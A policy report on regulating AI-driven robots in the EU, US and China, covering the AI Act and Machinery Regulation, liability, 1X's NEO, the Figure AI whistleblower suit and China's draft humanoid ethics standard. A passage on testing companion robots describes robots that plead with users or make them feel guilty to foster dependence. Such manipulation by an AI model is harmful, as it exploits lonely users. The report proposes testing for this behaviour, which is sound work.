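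The permitted uses of the data are harder to reconcile. The Machinery Regulation requires the records "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, while the AI Act's logs are also meant to help companies find problems after sale. If the Brno robot's records showed that it often detected people late, it would be absurd to let the company show them to an inspector but not use them to improve the detector. The company can probably keep a second set of records for that purpose, but simplification was supposed to remove such duplication.

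The Omnibus has ended the direct overlap for machinery but has not combined the two sets of rules. The Commission must include the AI Act's rule on logs when it amends the Machinery Regulation. It should set a single minimum retention period of one year for logs and let companies use the data to improve safety. The Machinery Regulation also requires a five-year record of safety software versions, which would help an investigator identify the version running when somebody was hurt.

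### Industry's case and the workers' reply

Before the Omnibus, Perlo and colleagues complained that the overlap created "confusing and tangled requirements". Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that AI safety components in machinery could face obligations under both laws. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says a manufacturer should no longer have to assess its AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another. This could save a company with ten engineers months.

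But the Omnibus notes that the Act already let companies fold AI risks into their existing risk and quality management, so the duplication was probably smaller than a count of the two laws' requirements suggests. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that Siemens and ASML also lobbied for the change, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally pressed for it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

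Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the change leaves workers facing uncertainty until August 2028. It argues that companies should remain responsible for the new risks they create. It also warns that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The final definition should cover these braking systems, since a failure would clearly endanger people.

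The complaint about legal limbo is only partly right, because the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems apply from January 2027. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stresses that this date has not changed. The AI Act's rules for other products also start in August 2028, so people who work beside robots will wait no longer for protection if the Commission meets its deadline.

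If it doesn't, the AI Act will not fill the gap, because machinery is no longer in Section A. Parliament and EU governments have two months to object to the Commission's text, and can extend this by two more. Companies then need time to redesign and test their robots. The Commission should therefore adopt the text by mid-2027, which would leave about a year for this. Consumers should want the same, since families are even less able than warehouse operators to examine a robot's training data.

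Penalties may also become less consistent. The AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that breach its high-risk duties, while the Machinery Regulation lets each EU country set its own penalties. Neither law will show the public how well robots are performing. Liu argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) that existing rules don't provide regular information about where robots are working and how they change people's jobs. Reports of serious incidents would help authorities find faults, but nobody could calculate an incident rate without knowing how many hours the robots had operated.

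### Why late standards matter

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

Suppose a standard required a detector to find at least 99.9% of people in a set of test images, including people who were kneeling or partly hidden. If the Brno detector passed, the company would not have to defend the choice of images or the threshold, and an authority that doubted the robot would have to explain why passing was not enough. The presumption would not cover anything outside the standard, such as how the robot falls. The company could also prove compliance without using the standard, but this usually takes more work.

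A standard would tell the notified body what to check for, though the company would still need the compulsory outside check. Without a standard, notified bodies might demand quite different evidence, and companies could look for the least demanding one. Delays in agreeing a standard probably hurt small companies most, because large ones can pay experts to build a case from general principles.

The Omnibus offers a temporary solution by letting manufacturers use the standards written for the AI Act until there are AI standards for machinery. A document on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website lists this among the advantages of the Omnibus and says that industry has received the law well. But the AI Act's standards are late, and Social Europe points out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. This is a strong objection, because the presumption of conformity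 has little to apply to until the Commission adds the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and the Commission expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time, it can write common specifications, which have the same legal effect. It should be ready to do this for the detection of people, which is too important to safety to wait for a perfect standard. Meanwhile, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to consider the state of science and technology.

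The assessors may not be ready either. Notified bodies under the AI Act must apply for particular types of technology, such as AI that processes images and video. But the Act's list of product codes no longer includes machinery, which was the first entry in Section A. A body that checks the Brno detector will therefore be designated under the Machinery Regulation, and experience inspecting vehicle lifts does little to prepare it for that job. National authorities could sensibly still use the AI Act's technology codes when they decide which bodies are competent.

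### Where small companies and universities can test

Universities have considerable freedom in their own laboratories because the Machinery Regulation does not apply to machines specially designed for research and temporary use there. The exemption does not cover a robot that starts doing useful work in a warehouse. Anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use counts as a manufacturer, so a university could take on a manufacturer's duties without selling anything.

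In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. The AI Act exempts the company from the Act's administrative fines if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the company must still pay for any harm it causes. It can also get a report on what it has demonstrated, which may speed up later assessment. For a small company, early advice from the authority may be worth more than the protection from fines.

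Each EU country must have access to at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. Under the Omnibus, however, the sandbox rules will apply to high-risk AI in machinery only once the Machinery Regulation includes the AI requirements. The Brno company may therefore be unable to use a sandbox for its detector until 2028, by which time it needs to have finished most of the design.

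A new article lets EU countries allow tests of such systems in real workplaces sooner. The company and an authority must agree on a plan, qualified people must supervise the test, and participants must normally give informed consent. A test can last six months and may be extended by another six. A warehouse worker may not feel free to refuse a test that her employer wants, so the authority should require the employer to offer her other work at the same pay.

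For other high-risk AI, the Act also requires that testers can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, but the new article does not include this condition. The omission is understandable, since nobody can reverse a collision, but it makes barriers, speed limits and trained supervisors more important during the test.

Before a robot reaches a workplace, its manufacturer can test it at facilities funded jointly by the EU and its member countries. These facilities are organised into several networks, including AI-MATTERS for manufacturing and TEF-Health for healthcare. A small company can use their equipment and staff instead of building its own test hall. The facilities could also make evidence easier to compare by testing robots from different manufacturers on the same floor, with the same obstacles. Universities, which run some of these sites, could publish the test methods and overall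 results even if each company's data stayed confidential.

### Who pays after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether built into a robot or supplied separately, so the supplier of a defective model can be liable as well as the robot's maker. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its robot is still liable for the robot.

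Suppose the Brno robot fails to detect a worker kneeling beside a pallet and breaks her wrist. She has to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

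The court also presumes a defect if the robot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the worker to prove her claim even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. This is a reasonable compromise, because the worker can't inspect the weights of a neural network, and the company can at least run tests on it.

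The company can't escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory if a later update under its control made it dangerous, or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety. The court can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The company may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, unless the country concerned has excluded this defence. That argument would be weak here, because an afternoon of tests with people kneeling would probably have revealed the fault.

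The delay to the AI requirements also affects her claim. If unsuitable training data caused the failure, a breach of a mandatory data rule would help her establish a defect. Until the Commission adds that rule, she has to rely on the Machinery Regulation's more general requirements.

The time limits are also poorly matched. She normally has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The company has to keep records of the robot's safety decisions for only one year. If she first consults a lawyer after fourteen months, the best evidence may be gone, and a court cannot order the company to disclose data it no longer has. The Commission should require companies to preserve the relevant records after any reported injury until the deadline for claims has passed.

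The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It does not cover discrimination or a loss of privacy by itself. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI and to link somebody's fault to what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal makes little difference to a worker with a broken wrist, whose injury the existing Directive covers. But an old woman whose robot gets her out of bed against her will, without injuring her, would have to rely on national law and, in most cases, prove that somebody was at fault.

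## Humanoid robots in American homes and workplaces

An old woman whose robot gets her out of bed against her will would have no better protection in the United States. No American agency has to approve a household humanoid before it goes on sale, and the planned international standard for balancing robots excludes homes. 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, nonetheless opened pre-orders in October 2025 for NEO, a humanoid for housework. 1X (2026) claims to have sold its entire first year's production, over 10,000 robots, in five days. These may be reservations rather than completed sales, because a refundable $200 deposit is enough to reserve a robot, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

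### What NEO does by itself

NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Synthetic tendons move its limbs and limit the force it can exert by accident. If it fell over like a uniform rod, it would release about 250 joules, less than half as much as the average humanoid, but carrying its maximum load of 25 kilograms at chest height would more than double that. NEO can also lift 70 kilograms, which takes nearly 700 newtons, so it can exert considerable force despite its soft body.

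According to The Robot Report, 1X promises that NEO will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. The owner can schedule chores by voice or in an app. But at first NEO will do only basic jobs on its own, and 1X will block it from cooking. Bernt Børnich, the company's founder, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well to begin with.

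SlashGear reports that The Wall Street Journal spent a day with 1X's NEO robot at the company's headquarters in October 2025, and that the robot completed no tasks on its own. Smartmania describes an early press trial in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO's every movement. Even with this help, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

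NEO may have improved since then. 1X has announced that the robot is starting to learn on its own, and has given it new hands with touch sensors and force control. But in July, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that reliable autonomy was still the missing part.

### When a person takes over

If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who operates the robot from elsewhere in the United States. The employee can connect only during a booked session, after the owner lets them in with a spoken command or a phone. NEO has rings of light in place of ears, which change colour while somebody else is in control. The employee sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head and moves the robot using a headset. 1X also uses each session to train NEO's model. Owners can operate the robot themselves in the same way, from anywhere in the world.

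1X's NEO robot has four microphones and can remember where somebody left the keys. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and to let owners mark rooms the robot may not enter. Smartmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it. Guests are in a weaker position than the owner because they did not agree to the operator's session and may not know what the robot's coloured lights mean.

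Børnich describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy 1X's NEO robot in 2026 provide data from their homes so that the company can improve it. 1X says that sharing data is optional and that the robot works without it. Customers have no easy way to check what data leaves the house, so an outside auditor should check for them.

Remote control may make the robot safer in some ways, since a person can see when a glass is about to slide off a tray. It also brings new faults. SlashGear reported that a Tesla robot collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected. Each robot should record who or what was controlling it. Otherwise a company could count hours of skilled human operation as evidence that its software is safe, and an injured person might not know whether to blame the software or the operator.

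### Robots delivered so far

In April 2026, 1X announced full-scale production of its household humanoid, Neo, at its factory in Hayward, California. The first robots went to the company's own laboratory and to internal home tests. Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X planned to reach private customers by the end of the year. No customer delivery has been publicly confirmed yet, so there is no public record of Neo's faults in ordinary homes. Other humanoids reached homes or customers earlier. Ingold's *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (2026) notes that Figure AI began testing its third model in homes in late 2025, and that the Chinese company Unitree was already shipping its $4,900 R1.

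The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* describes 1X's approach as partly "ship and iterate". Internal testing is a sensible first step, but a small test fleet can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault causes one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours of use. Fifty test robots, each working two hours a day, would have one such failure about every 100 days, while robots in 10,000 homes would have about two a day at the same rate of use.

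### If an update lets the robot cook

If 1X sent out an overnight update that let NEO cook, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the main federal agency for household products, would not have to approve it. The agency can seek recalls, and companies must notify it within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. But it has no mandatory standard for consumer robots with AI. Ingold notes that the CPSC acknowledges that testing before sale is insufficient for products that keep learning afterwards. However, a software fault is easier to correct than a faulty heater, because 1X could disable cooking in every home within hours.

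The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to protect staff from recognised serious hazards and to report a work-related death within eight hours. These rules cover someone working beside a humanoid robot in a warehouse, and probably a care worker sent by an agency to a private home, but they do not cover the family living there.

The Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive customers, such as by promising to blur faces and not doing it. Federal rules also require a parent's consent before a company collects data online from a child under 13. A robot's owner can consent for her own children but not for visiting neighbours' children. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers such as face scans, and allows damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. If NEO scanned the faces of ten party guests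 there without their consent, 1X could owe them between $10,000 and $50,000 in total.

Ingold also lists new AI laws in Colorado, California and Texas, but they would probably do little about a kitchen fire. Colorado's law mainly targets AI that influences decisions such as hiring and lending, and California's targets developers of the most powerful models. State liability law matters more, because it lets an injured person sue the maker.

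Finally, a shop or insurer can insist on private certification even though the law does not.

| Duty | Before or after harm? | What it misses when the robot starts to cook |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer product safety | Mostly after, through reports and recalls | The update can reach every home before anyone reports a hazard |
| Workplace safety | Before in principle, but inspections often follow an injury | The employer may not know that the robot's behaviour has changed |
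| Privacy and consumer protection | Consent comes before, most enforcement after | An honest description of the update satisfies these rules even if the cooking is dangerous |
| Liability | After | The victim may struggle to find out which version was running |
| Private certification | Usually before sale | The certificate describes the old version unless the laboratory also tests updates |

Companies could fill part of this gap by sending the CPSC a short notice before any update that adds a hazardous ability. The notice should describe the new ability, how the company tested it and how to switch it off. Minor improvements to how a robot folds shirts would not need one.

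### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Until a robot goes on sale, its future users depend largely on the maker's own safety staff. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims Figure fired him for warning that its robots were dangerous.

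Gruendel officially started work at Figure in October 2024. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* recounts his allegation that the company then had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. He says its leaders approved a safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. When the chief executive, Brett Adcock, asked what it would take to put the robots in homes, Gruendel wrote a second plan. He alleges that Adcock skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version.

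Gruendel's most alarming allegation concerns a July 2025 impact test of the Figure 02 robot. He says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain, which he calculated to be more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. To check the comparison, an outside engineer would need to know the force in newtons, how long the contact lasted and which part of the body the pain threshold was for, but press accounts of the suit give none of these. Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

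Gruendel also claims that Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety plan, then weakened it. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel alleges the change came in the same month the company closed a large investment round. Gruendel says he warned executives that the change could look fraudulent. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) adds his claims that Figure dropped work on certifying an emergency stop, and that it removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.

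Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. He says the company cited a "change in business direction", weeks after giving him a good review and a $10,000 raise. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. If the review and the stated reason are as he describes, Figure will have to explain how they fit with its claim of poor performance, but they would not prove his claims about the robots.

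Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. No ruling on his allegations appears to have become public, so they remain one side's account.

### What an internal safety officer can do

A safety officer can run tests, propose changes and halt a dangerous practice only while the chief executive backs him. Gruendel says he had this backing at first and then lost it, while Figure says it dismissed him for doing his job badly. An independent laboratory could settle part of this dispute by repeating the impact test, but that would not show why Figure dismissed him.

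Gruendel's colleagues could turn to California's workplace safety agency, which can inspect a company's premises, and the state requires employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries. Figure's future customers had much less protection, because the duty to report defects to the CPSC applies to products already on the market and would not normally cover a prototype.

The lack of product rules may also weaken whistleblower protections. California protects employees who tell a manager about something they reasonably believe breaks a law or regulation. An engineer who warns that a robot could fracture someone's skull in a warehouse can point to workplace safety law, but if he warns that it could do the same in a future customer's kitchen, he may struggle to name a rule the company is breaking.

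A lawsuit is also a slow way to tell the public about a danger. Gruendel's warnings became widely known only after he lost his job, nearly four months after the alleged impact test. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* describes a similar suit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who alleges that the company dismissed him for raising concerns about its chatbot. Neither suit proves that such dismissals are common, but engineers who read about them may decide to keep quiet.

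Before testing a humanoid in anyone's home, a company should have to give an outside body its safety plan and the results of its impact tests. It should also have to tell that body if it weakens the plan or if its head of safety leaves. The head of safety should be able to send a disputed result to the body directly, and the company should be able to reply. This would require little paperwork from an honest company. It would also protect Figure if Gruendel's claims are false, because the company could point to records it filed before the dispute began.

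### Rules for factories and rules for living rooms

Some robot makers worry more about bad regulation than about a lack of it. Agility Robotics' *Industrial Humanoid Policy* offers six recommendations for a "healthy" regulatory environment. It introduces them by arguing that innovative companies don't want "arbitrary regulations that stifle creativity" but must take seriously their responsibility to the people the technology could affect.

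The worry is reasonable, because a rule requiring every robot to cut its power when somebody presses a red button would make Digit fall over. But a duty to report injuries would leave engineers free to design the robot as they liked. Agility is also writing about industrial humanoids, whose buyers have safety managers, lawyers and legal duties to their staff. A family with a NEO has none of these, so an argument for light rules in factories doesn't carry over to homes.

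Ingold, who works in AI governance, wants rules for consumers before the first serious injury. His title overstates the problem, since he lists many rules that already apply. He is right, however, that no single agency is responsible for the whole robot. He also says, mistakenly, that ISO updated its standard for personal-care robots in 2025.

He proposes four tiers of risk. Smart speakers would be in the lowest, followed by mobile robots without arms, such as robot vacuum cleaners. Household robots with arms would be high risk, and humanoids that care for children, patients or old people would be in the highest tier. This is sensible, but the same NEO could move from the third tier to the fourth when an elderly relative moves in. 1X hopes eventually to help elderly and disabled people but admits that it is still refining such uses, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in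 2026*. Some families won't wait for that work to finish, and a warning in the manual won't stop them from asking the robot to lift someone. A maker that has not passed the stricter assessment should therefore have to make its robot refuse to lift people.

Ingold's best idea comes from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make to its software and how it will test them. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. For NEO, a plan might allow any update that improves the detection of people without slowing the robot's response. An update that lets NEO cook would fall outside the plan and need a separate assessment. Ingold is too optimistic in calling this approach "directly transferable", because a medical device has a defined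 purpose, while 1X wants NEO to do almost anything around the house. The CPSC also has no general power to approve products before sale, so Congress would have to grant it.

He also cites the federal rules for small commercial drones as a model. Those rules let an industry grow while limiting the danger. But they rely on trained pilots and on restrictions on flying over people, whereas a household robot works next to people who have had no training.

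His liability proposal needs more caution. A company that followed an approved safety framework would be liable only if it had been negligent, while one that didn't would be liable without proof of negligence. This gives companies a reason to comply. But many states already let people injured by a defective product win without proving that the maker was negligent, at least for some kinds of defect. If the framework were weak, victims would lose that advantage and get little safety in return. A fairer reward for complying would be a quicker assessment of the company's next update.

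Ingold would also require companies to report injuries, near misses, privacy violations and unexpected autonomous behaviour. That requirement would have covered the punching of the refrigerator, if it happened as Gruendel says. Ingold concedes that assessing robots before sale could put American companies at a disadvantage, and that the current administration is unlikely to support new federal rules soon. Congress could start with the reporting requirement because it is the cheapest of his proposals.

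### A commission on robotics

On 4 June 2026, Senators Dave McCormick, Todd Young and John Hickenlooper introduced the National Commission on Robotics Act, S. 4686, which would create an independent commission to study American leadership in robotics. A week later, Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy* (2026) reported that the bill had gone to the Senate's Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee.

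A summary from Young's office lists the commission's topics: competitiveness, the domestic market, foreign governments' policies, the workforce, supply chains, and cooperation between government, industry and universities. The list does not include safety. Young says the aim is to keep the United States ahead of China. The commission could recommend policies but would have no power over any product. Washington's ban on new foreign models will more directly affect which robots Americans can buy.

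The senators could add safety to the commission's remit without changing the bill's purpose, since a serious injury in a customer's home could make it harder for American robot makers to compete. The commission could work out which agency should receive reports about household robots, a question that Ingold says current law leaves open. It would have to publish an interim report within a year of its creation and a final report within two. Even if Congress created it by the end of 2026, the final report might not appear until late 2028, about a year after 1X hopes to be able to build more than 100,000 NEOs a year.

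## China's standards committee and its proposed ethics rules for humanoids

In China, the ministry that promotes humanoid robots also writes many of the rules for them. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed writing a mandatory national standard that would require a humanoid to show that it is a robot, get a person's agreement before any intimate contact and avoid making people emotionally dependent on it. No company currently has to follow the proposal.

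Chinese guidance on humanoids used to be much vaguer. In July 2024, five organisations in Shanghai, including the city's law society and an AI industry association, asked makers to guarantee that their robots would "effectively safeguard human dignity", according to OODA Loop's *China's Laws of Robotics* (2024). A laboratory can't measure dignity the way it can check whether a robot touches someone who hasn't agreed.

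### Who sits on the committee

MIIT began consulting on a standards committee for humanoids in September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on the establishment plan for the standardization technical committee*. Under MIIT's founding plan, *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, the committee is to draft industry standards, promote them and train people. Its members are to be industry and technical experts from companies, research institutes and universities. The Chinese Institute of Electronics, a professional society, hosts the secretariat. The committee is to write standards for uses that include home care, but the plan reserves no seats for older people, disabled people or care workers.

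The committee started work in December 2025, by which time its scope had grown to include all embodied AI. Yin Chengxin, who heads planning in its secretariat, told 杨 (2026), a reporter for China Electronics News, that the committee has six working groups and plans another on data. Yin says humanoids change monthly and sometimes weekly. The committee therefore wants companies to start preparing a standard while they are still building prototypes, and to apply it once mass production starts.

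This could be much faster than the three years expected for the international standard on balancing robots. It also favors the companies whose prototypes come first. If a standard for robot hands is based on one company's design, its rivals may have to redesign theirs for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Planned standards and standards in force

On 28 February 2026, the committee published a national "standard system" for humanoids and embodied AI. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users helped develop it, according to Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI*. The system has six parts: common foundations, computing for the robot's "brain", limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

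The system is a plan for standards that mostly haven't been written yet. It shows where a standard on falls, for example, would belong, but doesn't specify how a robot may fall. In August, MIIT published a draft guideline that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and applying them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Some planned standards are very specific, such as one for humanoids in electrical substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points, according to 周's *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (2026).

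China approved its first six national standards for humanoids in October 2026, and they take effect in 2027, according to Sina's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). Officials had approved work on a first series in April 2025, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). If these are the same standards, developing them took about 18 months. The six standards are probably voluntary, since MIIT is only now proposing mandatory standards for basics such as electrical and mechanical safety.

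Chinese national standards numbered GB/T are voluntary until an official rule cites them, as IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* explains. In November, MIIT published draft measures that would cite one by requiring every robot to carry a code in its format. Mandatory standards bind companies without such a rule, because Chinese law already forbids making, selling or importing products that fail them.

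| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind makers? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard system | Published in February | No |
| Guideline for 100 standards | Draft | No |
| First six national standards | Approved, in force from 2027 | Probably only if a rule or contract requires them |
| Measures on identification codes | Draft | Not yet |
| Nine mandatory standards, including ethics | Proposed projects | Not yet |

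### What the ministry proposed in December

MIIT's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), lists nine projects for mandatory standards and asks for comments by email between 3 and 9 December. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) describes the projects as planned, with none of the standards final or in force. According to Stan's *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (2026), the projects cover ethics, electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and the management of complete machines.

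The drafters of the ethics standard have 18 months to complete it, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). They include public bodies, universities and the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot. If MIIT approves the project in January 2027, their deadline will be around July 2028.

In a report for the state news agency, 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, summarise the main requirements:

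| Subject | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity | The robot keeps indicating that it is a robot while it is switched on |
| Emotion | It limits "excessive" companionship, does not induce dependence and has a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode |
| Touch | The user actively confirms intimate contact |
| Data | The user gives informed consent, private situations trigger automatic protection, and the maker encrypts biometric data |
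| Deletion | Stored data disappears within set time limits, and nobody can recover any of it after the robot is scrapped |
| Traceability | Each robot has a unique code that nobody can alter |

The standard would also set out responsibilities for developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. Product standards normally concern makers, so duties for a regulator would be unusual, but they could be valuable, for instance if the regulator had to publish what it learned from complaints.

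Deleting a robot's data when it is scrapped protects the privacy of people it has filmed, such as a woman getting dressed, but can also destroy evidence of an injury. If a robot broke a resident's wrist and the care home scrapped it a week later, the home would have to erase everything on it. The separate standard on data recording should therefore make an exception for records of an injury.

The identification code would show which machine was involved. In the scheme that MIIT's committee launched in May, the code's 29 characters identify the country, company, product and individual robot, according to IT之家. The code stays the same when the software changes, so an investigator would still need a log of software versions.

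### Testing whether people know it is a robot

A laboratory could start with the rule on identity. The Chinese wording calls for a continuing indication, but two English accounts describe the rule differently. Global Times describes robots identifying themselves for as long as they are on, while Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* describes an announcement at start-up followed by periodic reminders. The two versions would protect people differently. If a robot announces itself every 30 minutes, a visitor who stays for ten minutes has a one in three chance of hearing it. A light on the robot's chest would always be on, but a blind visitor wouldn't see it.

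The laboratory could ask volunteers to spend ten minutes with the robot and then say what they thought it was. Everybody would recognise most of today's humanoids as robots, so the test would be more useful for a lifelike model such as the one UBTech unveiled in June. According to Eastern Eye, that model has silicone skin, can recognise and reproduce more than 20 emotional expressions and states, and costs about $137,000 in its premium version. Some of the volunteers should have poor sight, poor hearing or early dementia, and the laboratory should report their results separately.

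Remote control makes this clause harder to satisfy. When an employee is operating a robot from another city, as 1X's staff can do with NEO, the statement "I am a robot" is true but doesn't tell the person in the room the most important fact, that a human is in control. The standard should require the robot to show when this is the case.

### Testing consent to touch

For the clause on touch, the drafters first have to decide which kinds of contact are intimate. Washing someone surely counts, unlike shaking hands. Lifting an old woman out of bed should count too, though some manufacturers might describe it as transport.

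A laboratory could then use an actor for the conversation and a pressure-sensitive dummy for the contact. In each trial, the robot would offer to wash the person's back. The actor might say yes, say no or stay silent. In some trials, a daughter would agree on her mother's behalf, or a character on television would say "yes, please" while the robot waits for an answer. The robot should go ahead only after the actor agrees. As with the safe scenes in *HazardArena*, the laboratory must also count how often the robot fails to help after a clear yes.

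Speech recognition errors could lead a robot to touch someone who has refused. If a robot mishears "no" as "yes" once in 200 times, asking twice would reduce this to about once in 40,000 times, provided the errors are independent. They are unlikely to be independent when a stroke has slurred someone's speech, because the robot will probably mishear her the same way twice. Asking the second question on a screen, or giving her a button to press, would protect her better.

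As Global Times describes it, the clause requires confirmation before contact, which is too weak for contact that lasts several minutes. If a woman agrees to be helped up and changes her mind halfway, a robot that carried on would arguably still comply. The final text should let people withdraw their agreement at any moment and require the robot to reach a safe position before letting go. It also needs an exception for someone who has collapsed and can't answer.

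### Testing for emotional dependence

The ban on inducing dependence is the hardest of the three clauses to test. A laboratory can examine what the robot says by having an actor tell it a hundred times, in different ways, that she is going to see her sister. Judges could then count the replies that plead with her to stay or make her feel guilty. The laboratory should first load the robot with several months of invented memories about her, because a model may become manipulative only when it has a lot of information about its user.

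This test would catch crude manipulation, but researchers would have to follow real users to find out whether people become dependent on a robot that is simply charming. Suppose 10% of people become dependent on a robot when its emotional mode is off and 15% when it is on. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 690 people in each group and probably at least six months, during which the maker would have updated the software several times.

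An auditor could get an answer sooner by looking at the company's goals. Separate guidelines from China's science ministry discourage developers from designing robots to maximise the time people spend with them or to deepen people's attachment to them, Eastern Eye reports. Such a goal would show up in the company's training objectives, sales targets and staff bonuses.

Even the one-touch control may not be simple. If a robot has a separate program for facial expressions and a soothing voice, a button can turn it off. But if the same learned model chooses all the robot's words, there may be no separate emotional part to turn off. The laboratory would have to repeat the conversations with the mode off and check that the pleading had stopped.

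### How much companionship is too much?

Governments have good reasons to set rules on emotional dependence on robots instead of leaving the matter to contracts. A company has an obvious reason to make a robot that people can't bear to give up. A lonely buyer can't see which behaviour the robot's designers rewarded, and someone already dependent on the robot is badly placed to judge whether she should be.

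China already has such rules for software. Rules that took effect in July 2026 aim to prevent emotional dependence on chatbots, bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require platforms to deal with users who become infatuated, according to Hindustan Times' *China proposes rules to prevent people from getting emotionally attached*. They would probably also cover a companion robot that gets its conversation from an online service.

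The two sets of rules could conflict. CNews' *Китай выпустил проект правил взаимодействия с антропоморфным ИИ* (2025) reports that the December 2025 draft of the chatbot rules directed providers to assess users' emotions and dependence and to intervene when necessary. A home robot that did this would have to watch its owner for signs of distress, but under the ethics standard it should protect her privacy at the times when distress is most likely. The robot could assess her on its own computer and discard the recording, but somebody would have to check that it did.

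The limit on "excessive" companionship is more doubtful than the other clauses. A widower may know that his companion is a machine and still prefer playing cards with it for six hours to sitting alone. Constant disclosure, confirmation of touch and an off switch leave that decision with him, but a limit on hours would take it away. MIIT would need good evidence of harm to justify such a limit for competent adults. Banning robots from pleading with users or making them feel guilty would deal with much of the danger without restricting how long he can spend with his companion. Stricter rules for children are easier to defend.

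Eastern Eye also reports that MIIT does not want makers to put basic companionship behind a paywall. Such a rule would stop a company from getting someone attached to a robot and then charging them to keep talking to it.

### The industry behind the rules

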